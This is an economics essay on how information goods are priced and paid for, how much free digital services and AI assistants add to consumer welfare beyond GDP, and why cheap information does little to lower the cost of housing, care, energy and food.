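By charging customers different amounts, companies can reach some of the people a single price would exclude. Varian (1997) argues in *Versioning Information Goods* that sellers should price information by its value to each buyer, not by its cost. The language company can't tell by looking at a customer whether they would pay $12 or $5, but it can sell two versions and let customers choose.

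Suppose the company removes the advanced lessons and sells the rest as a basic version for $4, while the full program costs $9. A casual learner values the basic version at $4.50 and buys it. A keen learner values it at $6, so would come out $2 ahead with the basic version but $3 ahead with the full one, and buys the full one. The company takes in $13 million and spends $10.02 million. Everyone has a copy, and most of the money for the first one comes from the keen learners, who value the program most.

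However, the company has made its product worse on purpose by removing the lessons, which saves it nothing and may even cost money. Each casual learner gets 50 cents less value than the full program would provide, but is still far better off than with no program. In 2001 Varian gave the example of Yahoo, which charged $9.95 a month for current share prices and delayed the free ones by 20 minutes so that some people would pay.

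Selling several products as a bundle at one price can also raise more money. In Varian's example, Mark would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, and Noah would pay $100 and $120. If the company sells the programs separately, at one price for each, it earns the most by charging $100 apiece, and the two men spend $400. Each would pay $220 for the pair, so a bundle brings in $440. The programs cost almost nothing to copy, so the company can add another to the bundle without worrying whether every buyer will use it.

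Subscriptions to music and film services work the same way. They also come close to Coase's two-part price, because a subscriber who has paid the monthly fee can watch one more film at no extra charge. People who would watch only a film or two a month may still find the fee too high.

Bundles make it harder for new firms to compete, because a firm with only a better spreadsheet has to win over people who already have one as part of a package. When Sun Microsystems began competing with Microsoft in office software, it offered a whole suite, StarOffice, for free.

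### Somebody else pays

Someone other than the user can pay for the first copy. Microsoft earned its money from other software and gave away its web browser, Internet Explorer, which Newman notes cost well over $100 million a year to produce and maintain. Red Hat gives away a version of the Linux operating system and sells support to the companies that use it.

| Way of paying | Who pays for the first copy | Who may still go without |
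|---|---|---|
| One price per copy | buyers | anyone who values it below the price |
| Subscription | subscribers | light users |
| Several versions | mainly buyers of the best version | few people, but some get less |
| Advertising | advertisers | audiences that advertisers don't want |
| Cross-subsidy | buyers of another product | users of products with nothing to sell alongside |
| Donations | the people who give | anyone who needs something donors ignore |
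| Public funding | taxpayers | anyone whose needs officials overlook |
| Prizes and commissions | the sponsor | depends on whether the winner may charge |

Advertising made most familiar online services free. If advertisers pay the language company $6 for each user, two million users bring in $12 million and nobody has to pay to learn, so even someone who values the program at 10 cents can use it.

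Advertisers pay for the chance to sell something, so their spending follows the audience's buying power. Lessons for business travellers may attract plenty of advertising and lessons for refugees hardly any, however much refugees need them. Snap, for example, earns far less per user outside North America and Europe. Advertising can therefore make a service free everywhere but provide little money for products made for poor people.

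Users also give up time and attention, and often personal information, because advertisers pay more when they know who is watching. Newman cites an estimate that advertisements based on a person's past behaviour sell for 2.7 times the ordinary rate. That money can fund better services, but the users who supply the information don't get to bargain over it.

Public funding and prizes take the whole cost away from users. Varian compares the public funding of artists with public universities, which pay staff to publish their research as part of the job. He also describes a tax on a related product, such as the 3 per cent that a 1992 American law added to the price of certain recording media, with the proceeds going to musicians and others in the business. A prize can work well when the sponsor knows what it wants, but much less well for a kind of program nobody has thought of yet.

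### Why so many online prices are zero

Anderson argued that services were free because their marginal cost had fallen almost to zero and prices had followed. Newman offers a different history, in which low costs play only a small part.

In the early 1990s ordinary people had no convenient way to pay online. Websites could sign up to accept credit cards, but checking a payment could take days. Ethan Zuckerman, who worked at the web-hosting firm Tripod, recalled trying dozens of ways to make money, including subscriptions and T-shirts. Selling advertising was easier. AT&T is said to have bought the first banner advertisement in October 1994, on *Wired*'s website, and Tripod soon developed the pop-up. By 2015 companies were spending more than $150 billion a year on digital advertising.

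Piracy was the second influence. Napster, a service for swapping music files, started in 1999 and at its peak had 25 million users sharing 80 million files. A court stopped it within about a year, but similar services replaced it, so record companies had to compete with free music. A co-founder of the streaming service Spotify said the idea had been to build something better than piracy.

The remaining causes are psychological. People much prefer a price of zero to a price of one cent, and they are bad at judging costs that aren't in money. In one study, people said they would disclose at most about nine pieces of personal information, then gave away nearly twice as many. In another, almost half of internet users said online advertisements had no effect on them, but experiments showed that the advertisements persuaded and distracted people.

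This history explains why free services persisted after card payments became easy. Companies that were used to collecting attention and data had little reason to start charging.

Newman goes too far, however, in setting this history against the cost-based one. Piracy spread because copying had become cheap. Napster's users, like the second seller of the language program, could charge nothing because somebody else had paid for the first copy. Cheap copying pushed prices down much as Bertrand's model predicts, which cost the music companies money. Anderson was right about the pressure on prices but wrong to think that marginal cost alone was enough to predict how the business would survive.

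### Ignoring a small cost

Newman's objection to rounding small costs down to zero applies to a firm with no other source of income, but not to many of the firms that offer free services.

Suppose a search engine handles a billion searches a month. Each search costs a tenth of a cent and brings in one cent from advertisers, so the company earns $9 million a month. If it charged users the tenth of a cent, it would earn a full cent on each search. But if it then lost one search in ten, it would earn $9 million again, and any larger loss would leave it worse off. Newman's own evidence about the appeal of a zero price suggests that it would lose far more than one in ten.

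Newman concedes in a footnote that a subsidy can keep a firm going when its prices are below its costs, but replies that subsidies are nothing new. That is fair, and it narrows the disagreement. The search engine covers its costs by charging advertisers, who are easier to charge than users, and ordinary economics can explain that.

Billing can also cost more than it collects, as it would for Signal's server requests. If each card payment cost the language company 30 cents, charging a million people one cent each would bring in $10,000 and cost $300,000. Giving the copies away would leave it $290,000 better off, but it would still need another way to recover the $10 million.

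Cloud and AI companies charge fractions of a cent for tiny amounts of computing, but they combine each customer's charges into one monthly bill, which can still be large. Billing is therefore worthwhile for customers who use a lot in total, such as a business that runs AI agents all day. It isn't worthwhile for someone who asks a few short questions a day, unless the company can sell that person something else.

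### First copies without a price

Rifkin and other advocates of a shared economy point instead to free software and Wikipedia, which programmers and volunteers write without anyone having to buy a copy. If people will create things for one another without being paid, the $10 million problem may be smaller than economists think.

Volunteers produced Wikipedia, the world's most popular encyclopedia, which few people in 2000 would have expected. Newman accepts that individuals work without pay for many reasons, including social norms, the expectation of favours in return and enjoyment, and applies the argument about irrational pricing only to firms. Varian observed in 2005 that hundreds of thousands of people were already giving away blogs, videos and software.

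Making the first copy still takes somebody's time, but later copies can be free when volunteers do the work or when donors, companies or investors pay for it. Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, and donors pay for its servers and staff. Donors also cover Signal's bills. Many programmers work on Linux as employees of companies that depend on it, such as Red Hat and Intel. Those companies share the cost of an operating system that each would otherwise have to buy or write. Investors in firms like Moonshot AI pay to train open-weight models that anyone can then download.

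Voluntary payment has a mixed record. In 2000 the novelist Stephen King published *The Plant* in instalments on his website and said he would continue as long as readers paid for more than about three-quarters of downloads. The experiment failed, though Varian suggests that King may have chosen the wrong terms. Readers who expected others to pay had little reason to pay themselves, and those who didn't had none. Signal and Wikipedia, by contrast, can manage on donations from a small share of their users.

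Volunteers are also more likely to make some things than others. Programmers enjoy writing tools they need themselves, and enthusiasts will write about almost any subject. Fewer people want to test accounting software or translate safety manuals in their spare time. Even Eric Raymond, a well-known champion of open-source software, warned (as quoted by Newman) that music would stop being viable to produce if its price didn't cover the cost of making it.

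Varian thought in 2005 that free content was very unlikely to meet all of society's needs alone, but that it might be adequate alongside copyright and the other ways of paying. He was also optimistic because the technology that makes copies cheap makes first copies cheaper too. If the language program cost $1 million to write instead of $10 million, two million users could cover it at 51 cents each, which the casual learners could easily afford. Cutting the cost of a copy from one cent to nothing would lower that price by only a cent.

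## How much do free digital goods add to living standards?

If advertisers pay for the language program and all two million learners use it for free, the learners gain the full $17 million that it is worth to them. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a good is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Optimists have good evidence for much of their claim that such gains have raised living standards far more than official statistics suggest.

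### Why free goods barely register in GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Statisticians value each good at its price, so a free good adds nothing directly, however many people use it. The advertising that funds many free digital goods enters GDP only indirectly. A shoe company's advertisements, for example, are a cost that GDP includes only through the price of shoes. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) point out in *GDP-B* that advertising revenue is a poor guide to what users gain, because advertisers pay for the number of viewers, regardless of how much each viewer enjoys the content.

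Measured spending can fall while people become better off. If someone buys a $300 smartphone instead of a $200 camera and a $300 phone, they spend $200 less and can still take photos and make calls. Statisticians can correct for this by treating a better phone at the same price as a price cut, but the United States only began doing so for handsets in January 2018.

Perhaps for this reason, the information sector's share of American GDP was 4 to 5 per cent in 2016, the same as 35 years earlier.

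### What people would accept to give up a free good

Because free digital goods have no price, economists need another way to measure what they are worth. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers offered people money to go without a good. They asked each Facebook user in an American sample whether they would keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for a single sum, chosen at random between $1 and $1,000. The share of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve, and the sum that half of them refuse is the median value.

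The researchers made the offer real for one in every 200 respondents, and paid the money only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook for the month. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, since anyone who refused $50 when they would have accepted $40 could miss out on the money.

The median user wanted $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error overlap, so Facebook's value to users may not have fallen. People with more friends there wanted more money to leave, and people who also used Instagram wanted less, as we would expect if the answers reflected real preferences.

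The team then put hypothetical questions to about 65,000 people through Google Surveys, this time about losing a whole category of services for a year. Nobody received any money. The median answers for 2017 were:

| Category | Payment wanted for a year without it |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
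| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

These add up to about $32,000, more than half of American GDP per head that year. I doubt the total should count as an addition to income. People can ask for more money to give up a service than they could pay to keep it, and many need search engines and email to do their jobs, so part of the $17,530 probably covers lost earnings.

Another test in the same study gives much lower values. The researchers showed people small sets of losses, such as a year without email or a year of earning $500 less, and asked them to pick the best and the worst. Losing every search engine ranked as less bad than earning $1,000 less, and losing the entire internet as less bad than earning $5,000 less. A year of search is therefore worth under $1,000 by this method, compared with $17,530 by the other. The researchers expected a gap because a trade-off against salary is closer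 to asking what people would pay, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The two methods produce similar rankings of the goods, with a correlation of 0.91.

Even the lower figure is impressive. Losing search engines ranked as worse than losing $500 of pay, and most people pay nothing for them.

### Adding free goods to GDP

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits) is an attempt to put these values into the national accounts. Its simplest version adds to national income the money needed to compensate users for losing a free good. For Facebook, the median in the pooled data from the two years of paid experiments was $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. With 202 million American users, that comes to $102 billion in 2017, on top of a GDP of $19.39 trillion.

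Facebook didn't exist in 2003, so the whole $102 billion counts as growth since then. Including it raises total growth between 2003 and 2017 from 28.82 to 29.50 per cent, or about 0.05 percentage points a year. A second method gives 0.11 points a year, but it also needs the price at which nobody would have wanted Facebook, which is hard to estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used $2,152 a year, in 2003 money, after dropping the answers to the $1 and $1,000 offers. Including those answers raises the price to $8,126 and more than quadruples the estimated welfare gain.

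Real growth averaged 1.83 per cent a year over the period, so the 0.05 to 0.11 points a year from Facebook is a lot for one website. But it is far short of a new economic era, since even ten products as valuable as Facebook would add only about half a point to one point a year.

The same team asked 213 Dutch students how much they would want to be paid to go a month without their smartphone cameras, and covered a few students' lenses with tape that would break if peeled off. The median was about €68, for a part that costs $20 to $35 to make. The sample was small and the plausible range ran from €34 to €137, but even €34 a month adds up to far more in a year than the camera costs.

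These results don't show that growth has accelerated. Earlier generations also got large benefits that GDP missed, and Brookings' *How should we measure the digital economy* gives antibiotics and radio as examples. To show that digital goods have reversed the slowdown in measured productivity, researchers would have to value those older goods in the same way, but they can no longer survey the people who first used them.

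### Who gains most

Free goods should help poorer people most relative to their income. If two people each value Facebook at $372 a year, that is 3 per cent of income for someone earning $12,000 and 0.6 per cent for someone earning $60,000.

The largest test of this is *The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023), which covers 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. The researchers offered between $5 and $100 for a month off Facebook, and paid 113 people to do it. Of those surveyed, 81 per cent refused $5 and 24 per cent refused $100. The median value was $31, and country medians ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. People in the poorest neighbourhoods wanted about as much as people in the richest. The team used a separate ranking exercise to work out values for nine other services, including Google Search, YouTube and WhatsApp. The values for all ten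 totalled $2.52 trillion a year, or about 6 per cent of the countries' combined GDP.

The services were worth more relative to income in the poorer countries. For each extra $10,000 of GDP per head, their value as a share of GDP per head was about two percentage points lower. But that estimate weights countries by their number of Facebook users. With equal weights, the drop is about half as large and the evidence for it is weaker.

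Facebook accounts for $246 billion of the $2.52 trillion, so about nine-tenths of the total comes from rankings in which no money changed hands. Four of the eight authors were employees of Meta, Facebook's owner, with a financial interest in the company, and a fifth author worked there during the research. The sample included only Facebook users and no low-income countries; the poorest were Mexico and Romania. I would trust the claim that free services narrow the gap between rich and poor users in countries like these, but the results don't show whether the same is true in Malawi, where many people aren't online at all.

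### What AI assistants are worth to their users

The same method gives large and fast-growing estimates for AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users in July 2025 and March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a hypothetical payment of between $1 and $500.

| Survey | Average value per month | Median value per month | US users | Surplus per year |
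|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98.00 | $3.39 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 million | $172 billion |

A third survey, in July 2026, put the surplus at $183 billion, or about 0.6 per cent of American GDP. The latest increase came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly, according to Nguyen in *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the results.

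An earlier estimate put the consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes it from a newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, who compared it with about $7 billion of American revenue for the main AI companies. *Accounting for free goods in GDP, and the economic value of generative AI* (2025) calculates it as 82 million users times $98 a month for 12 months. The total is probably too high for 2024, because the $98 matches the average from the July 2025 survey, while a smaller survey in December 2024 found a median of only 52 cents.

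The gap between the average and the median matters more than any of this. The surplus figures use the average, which is the right way to calculate a total, but a small group of enthusiasts accounts for much of it. In March 2026, 12 per cent of users refused even $500 to give up AI. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average. If every user valued AI as the median user does, the surplus would be about $16 billion a year, less than a tenth of the headline figure. GDP-B used medians for Facebook, so the figures of $102 billion for Facebook and $172 billion for AI don't show that AI has overtaken Facebook.

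The totals could also be too low, because they count enthusiasts at $500 even if those users would want more, and because people may forget the AI built into search engines and other services. The median more than tripled in eight months, which suggests that ordinary users are also finding more uses for these tools.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Choice experiments rely on people knowing what a service does for them. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on 2,743 American Facebook users. The researchers asked how much money each would want to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the November 2018 elections. About 60 per cent named a price below $102. The researchers paid a random subset of these people $102 to deactivate and compared them with the rest, who stayed on Facebook.

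Leaving Facebook for four weeks freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone and some with friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. They also reported being slightly happier, by about 0.09 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. After the four weeks, they used Facebook roughly a fifth less than people who had stayed on it.

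After a month off Facebook, people also asked for up to 14 per cent less to stay off again, and Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual methods may overstate consumer surplus. If the full 14 per cent reduction applied to the GDP-B estimate of Facebook's value, the estimate would still be about $88 billion, down from $102 billion. The experiment left out the people who valued Facebook most, so it doesn't show whether a month away would have lowered their valuations.

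The effect on happiness is harder to reconcile with a large surplus. People who demand money to give up something, and then feel better without it, may be wrong about what it does for them. GDP has the same problem, since it counts cigarettes and slot machines at full price. A happiness score may also miss some of what Facebook offers, such as news, which people who left knew less about.

### Users who would pay for a platform not to exist

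Choice experiments can also overstate an app's benefits even when people judge its value to them correctly. Suppose all of Ana's friends arrange their weekends on one app. She would want $50 to quit by herself, because she would miss the parties, but she might pay $20 for everyone to quit at once, because they would then arrange their weekends some other way. An ordinary choice experiment would count the app as worth $50 to Ana, even though she would be better off if nobody had built it.

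*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), by the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, reports an experiment with more than a thousand American college students. On average, users wanted $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks, and $47 for Instagram, if other students stayed. They would have paid $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram to have other students at their university deactivate too. By this measure, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

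The usual experiment can get the sign of the surplus wrong as well as the size. It measures what one person loses by leaving while everyone else stays, and part of that loss is a penalty that the product itself created for non-users. In 2019, Dutch students put a median value of €536 on one month of WhatsApp. That figure may include some of this penalty, since the students told the researchers that they relied on WhatsApp to reach family, friends and classmates.

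The share of the total at risk depends on the product. A map app doesn't become a burden to one driver because other drivers use it. Search engines and email account for most of the value in the 2019 table, while social media and messaging together account for less than 2 per cent. The 13-country total is more at risk, because six of its ten services are social or messaging apps and the researchers used the value of Facebook to set the dollar value of everything else. College students may also feel more social pressure than other people, so the 64 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to all TikTok users.

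A milder version of this applies to maps and search. A person who lost online maps today would find fewer paper maps for sale and fewer people able to give directions than in 1995. The payment people would require to give up a service now therefore partly reflects the loss of alternatives, and it can exceed what they gained when the service first appeared.

### What the surplus can't do

Even after these discounts, free digital goods have made many people better off, and the gains have often been proportionally larger for people with less money. A teenager in a poor household can look up the same facts and watch the same lessons as a teenager in a rich one. Measures of living standards based only on income miss these gains, which is the optimists' strongest point.

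Post-scarcity in the weak sense, however, requires that everyone can easily meet their basic needs, and consumer surplus isn't money. Suppose a cleaner earns $20,000 a year and would want $5,000 to go without the internet for a year. GDP-B puts the cleaner's total income at $25,000, but the cleaner can pay rent only from the $20,000. Most of the $5,000 exists only while the cleaner keeps using the internet. The exception is money that a free service saves. If free video replaces a $50-a-month cable subscription, the household has $50 more each month for food or rent, but it can't save more than it used to spend.

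Governments can't spend this surplus. A 10 per cent tax on the $172 billion that AI users gained would come to about $150 a year for each user. Half of users value the tools at less than $138 a year, so a flat $150 charge would drive most of that half away and destroy the gain they got from the tools. Governments could tax the companies instead, but worldwide consumer revenue from AI tools was only an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025.

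The 2019 ranking exercise compared digital goods with other needs. Of the losses listed, Americans most wanted to avoid a year without a toilet at home, which they ranked as worse than losing the internet or taking a $20,000 pay cut.

The surplus also depends on rival goods that people have already bought, including phones, internet connections and electricity. The online surveys could not reach the roughly 11 per cent of Americans who didn't use the internet in 2018.

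Free services also compete for users' time, which may be why people who used Instagram or YouTube put a lower value on Facebook. The average American already spent 22.5 hours a week online in 2018. A new free app can be very popular but add little to living standards if its users take most of the time they spend on it from an app they liked nearly as much.

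## Can cheap information make food, housing, energy and care cheap?

Free films and news save households little money, because most never spent much on them. The average US household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). The average UK household spent £676.60 a week in the year to March 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Family spending in the UK*, and UK Data Service (2026) lists the largest categories.

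| Share of household spending | US, 2025 | UK, year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, including energy | 33.9% | 18% |
| Transport | 16.5% | 14% |
| Food | 13.0% | 11% |
| Entertainment or recreation | 5.0% | 12% |

The two countries sort their spending differently. The British housing figure, for example, leaves out mortgage interest and council tax, and the recreation figure includes package holidays. But in both, the biggest expenses are mostly homes, vehicles, fuel and food, which can't be copied like digital goods.

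The average American household spent $114 on reading in 2025, or 0.1 per cent of its total spending. It spent $4,084 on entertainment, but that category covers televisions, pets, toys and concert tickets as well as streaming. Phone service cost $1,460 in 2024, according to FRED's *Expenditures*, a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data series, and much of that money pays for masts, cables and staff. If everything in these three categories had been free in 2024, the average household would have spent 6.6 per cent less.

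Poorer households have even less to save. According to FRED, the poorest fifth spent $538 on audio and visual equipment and services in 2024, down from $643 in 2020. That was about 1.5 per cent of their spending. Figures from Meyers, Paulin and Thiel's analysis of the survey for the bureau imply that they spent about 42 per cent on housing and 16 per cent on food.

These shares are small partly because the optimists are right and music and news have become so cheap. Making digital goods even cheaper can therefore do very little for a family that is behind on its rent, unless cheap information also lowers the cost of its home.

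### The information in a house

Part of the cost of a home pays for information. Suppose a house costs $400,000, of which $40,000 pays for design, surveys, legal work and site management. If software did all of that for nothing, the house would still cost $360,000. Halving the cost of the information would save $20,000, halving it again would save $10,000, and a third halving would save only $5,000. Cutting all the other costs by a tenth would save $36,000, nearly as much as free information would.

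For any product, if an input that makes up a tenth of the cost becomes free, the total cost falls by only a tenth, as long as the producer keeps using the same amounts of everything else.

There is less room to cut the cost of care for people who are old or ill, because nearly all of it pays for somebody's time. Having a carer present at every hour takes 168 hours a week, which at $20 an hour costs about $175,000 a year, more than twice what the average American household spends on everything. If carers spend a tenth of their time on records and rotas, software that did all the paperwork would save about $17,500 a year and leave a bill of about $157,500.

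Information can sometimes reduce how much of the other inputs a producer needs. Suppose a care home has one carer awake for every eight residents at night, because somebody has to walk round and check on them. If sensors by the beds alert the carer when a resident gets up or falls, one carer might manage sixteen. Night wages per resident would halve, even if the sensors and software made up only 2 per cent of the home's costs. The savings are limited, though, because one carer can't help two residents to the toilet at once.

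### When one input becomes unlimited

Economists who study growth have a version of the cost-share limit for a whole economy. Suppose an economy needs thinking work and physical work in equal measure, and its output is the harmonic mean of the two:

output = 2 ÷ (1/thinking + 1/physical)

Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. The table shows how output changes as thinking work becomes more plentiful and physical work stays the same.

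| Thinking work | Physical work | Output | Share of income that pays for thinking work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| unlimited | 1 | 2 | 0% |

Unlimited thinking work only doubles output. A tenfold increase produces most of that gain, and further increases add very little.

The table leaves out the people who used to do the thinking, who are now free to do physical work. If they were half the workforce, and all of them moved and were as good at physical work as the people already doing it, physical work would rise to 2 and output to 4. That is a much larger gain, but it would take longer because accountants would have to retrain as nurses and plumbers.

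### Baumol's cost disease

In the table, the input that becomes a hundred times as plentiful ends up earning 1 per cent of income. The American economist William Baumol described the other side of this pattern in the 1960s. Services whose productivity hardly rises become more expensive compared with everything else, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

Suppose a factory worker makes ten radios an hour, a carer helps two people an hour to wash and dress, and both earn $20 an hour. The labour in a radio costs $2 and the labour in a care visit costs $10. Then new machines let the factory worker make 100 radios an hour, and factory wages rise to $60. The care company has to pay about $60 as well or lose its staff. The labour in a radio now costs 60 cents and the labour in a care visit costs $30, which is fifty times as much instead of five.

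An hour's wages still buy two care visits and now buy 100 radios, so people in work are better off. But a pensioner with a fixed $400 a week could once pay for 40 visits and can now pay for only 13. Rapid progress elsewhere can therefore make care harder to afford for the people who need it most unless their incomes rise with wages, and this counts against post-scarcity even in the weak sense.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply Baumol's idea to AI. They observe that farming and manufacturing have often shrunk as a share of GDP because their productivity grew quickly, while many services have grown. They argue that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

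Coey (2025) argues that even if total output grows slowly, AI could radically change large parts of the economy and bring big gains in living standards. In Coey's view, the important question is which sectors AI makes more productive, and by how much.

Medicine may be one of the goods that cheap information can make cheap. A drug is a physical good, but most of its value often lies in knowing which molecule to make, and many pills cost very little to produce once somebody knows. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post forecasting only modest economic growth from AI, suggests that AI's effect on research into cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's could matter more to people than its effect on output. A drug that delayed dementia by five years would also remove the need for those years of care, which no improvement in care work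 can do.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to quantify this. It treats production as a long list of essential tasks, some of which are "weak links" that hold back the rest. The idea owes much to the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

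Suppose the tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP become unlimited and nothing else changes. In the model, output is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ^ (σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. If σ is zero, it can't make up for the shortage at all. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of any one task makes output unlimited. The harmonic mean is the case where σ is one half.

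| Tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | +14% | +50% | +238% |
| Half of GDP, as in the harmonic mean | +26% | +100% | +700% |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, unlimited cognitive work of every kind raises output by just under a fifth. Even if machines supplied 95 per cent of all tasks without limit, output would be about 3.6 times as high, which is below the lower end of the range Keynes expected from a century of ordinary growth.

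The reliability of these figures depends mostly on σ. Jones and Tonetti mention a study by Young in which the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole is 0.4 to 0.5, a similar value. But the gain from free cognitive work is about 17 times as large when σ is 0.75 as when it is 0.25, and nobody has observed an economy in which a third of the work became free. The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks constant. If every displaced office worker moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, the gain in the same model would be nearly a half instead of a fifth.

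The history of computing supports a low σ. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. American income per person has kept growing at about 2 per cent a year, as it has for 150 years. In a May 2026 talk with the same title, Jones added that computing still earns only a few per cent of American income because its price has fallen so fast.

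### What became of Rifkin's examples

Energy was Rifkin's best example in 2014 of near-zero marginal cost spreading beyond digital goods, and some later developments support his forecast. Electricity from a new large solar plant cost about a tenth as much in 2024 as in 2010. Sunlight and wind are free, so on bright, windy days there is sometimes more electricity than anyone wants. Germany's wholesale price was below zero for 457 hours in 2024, about 5 per cent of the year, and for longer in 2025. Producers pay buyers to take the power in those hours because some earn a subsidy on each unit and others run plants that cost more to stop and restart than to keep running.

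German households paid about 40 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. Only about 16 cents of that covered generating and selling the electricity, while the rest went to networks, taxes and levies. If generation and sales had cost nothing, the price would still have been about 24 cents.

People also need electricity after dark. A household whose solar panels produce electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour might buy a $6,000 battery that delivers 8 kilowatt-hours every night for 15 years. The battery adds about 14 cents to each kilowatt-hour used at night, and it can't store July's solar power for January. The country needs some mixture of storage, long-distance cables and power stations that stand idle for most of the year. Customers pay for these fixed costs however little it costs to produce one more kilowatt-hour at noon in June.

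Negative prices also discourage building more solar farms, which would produce most of their power when it is worth least.

Rifkin expected nearly free energy within decades, so we can't reject his forecast based on a German electricity bill from 2025. Batteries have also become much cheaper. For the forecast to come true, networks and storage would now have to get cheaper as quickly as solar panels did, but networks consist largely of copper, steel, land and labour.

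Cheaper energy would do a lot of good, wherever it came from. Prices fell after the gas shock of 2022, and between the year to March 2023 and the year to March 2025 the poorest fifth of British households spent £3.00 less a week on energy but bought about 15 per cent more of it, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The survey is small and the ONS warns that detailed figures like these are uncertain, but they suggest that many of these households had been using less energy than they wanted.

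3D printing has done less than Rifkin and Lemley hoped. The machines have improved greatly, and hobbyists now buy millions of them, often for a few hundred dollars each. But the industry's total revenue in 2024 was only about $15 billion, roughly a thousandth of the value added by manufacturers worldwide.

Suppose a 3D-printed phone stand takes 50 grams of plastic at $20 a kilogram and three hours on a printer that costs 10 cents an hour. Each stand costs $1.30, even though the design is free. A factory might spend $10,000 on a steel mould and then make each stand for 20 cents. Printing is cheaper for runs of up to about 9,000, and the factory is cheaper after that. Printing saves the fixed cost of the mould but has a higher marginal cost than the factory, whereas digital copying lowered the marginal cost of music.

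That makes 3D printing very useful for spare parts, prototypes and medical implants shaped to fit one patient, but it cannot make ordinary goods almost free. Builders have also printed concrete walls for houses, but people still lay the foundations, put on the roof and install the wiring and plumbing, so the cost-share limit again restricts the savings.

### If machines change the method

The calculations so far mostly assume today's methods, and the optimists' best reply is that AI will change them. A farmer in 1850 who listed the costs of growing wheat would have found that most of the money went on people and animals. The farmer could have correctly concluded that better information would save little money with those methods, but a prediction based on this would have failed because later farmers stopped threshing by hand. Today one combine harvester does the work of dozens of people.

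Jones and Tonetti provide some of the strongest evidence for this reply, even though they are better known for the case against rapid growth. They estimate that machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If machines had improved but taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the growth in productivity since then would not have happened.

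This estimate is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call the measurement "heroic". Their results for some industries change a lot when they assume that automation was half as fast as they measured, or when they change σ.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how human-level AI and robots with dextrous hands could together replace almost all skilled human labour. Machines would then mine the materials, make the parts, assemble more robots and build the next factories and power stations. Early demand would be for humanoid robots, because most equipment today is designed for the human body. Production would start fairly slowly because people would have to help build the first robots, though AI could speed it up by designing the robots and managing the human workers.

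This changes the answer a lot in the house example. Suppose the other $360,000 of the price is $140,000 for site labour, $140,000 for materials and $80,000 for land.

| | Information | Site labour | Materials | Land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $40,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Free information | $0 | $140,000 | $140,000 | $80,000 | $360,000 |
| Robots also cut site labour by four-fifths | $0 | $28,000 | $140,000 | $80,000 | $248,000 |
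| Robots also halve the cost of materials | $0 | $28,000 | $70,000 | $80,000 | $178,000 |

Free information saves 10 per cent, and robots bring the total saving to 55 per cent. But robots can't make land, and its price may not stay at $80,000 when everything else gets cheaper.

Cutting the labour bill by four-fifths is plausible if suitable robots exist. A $30,000 robot that works 5,000 hours a year for five years costs $1.20 an hour, plus less than 10 cents for power. At a quarter of a person's speed, it would do an hour of human work for about $5. Repairs and supervision would add to that, but builders earn several times $5 an hour.

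If robots can also make robots, their number could grow quickly. Suppose 1,000 robots can build another 1,000 in a year, including their chips, motors and batteries. If the number kept doubling every year, there would be about a million after ten years and about a billion after twenty. The price of a robot would fall towards the cost of its materials and power, until the robots eventually ran short of metal, energy or places to work.

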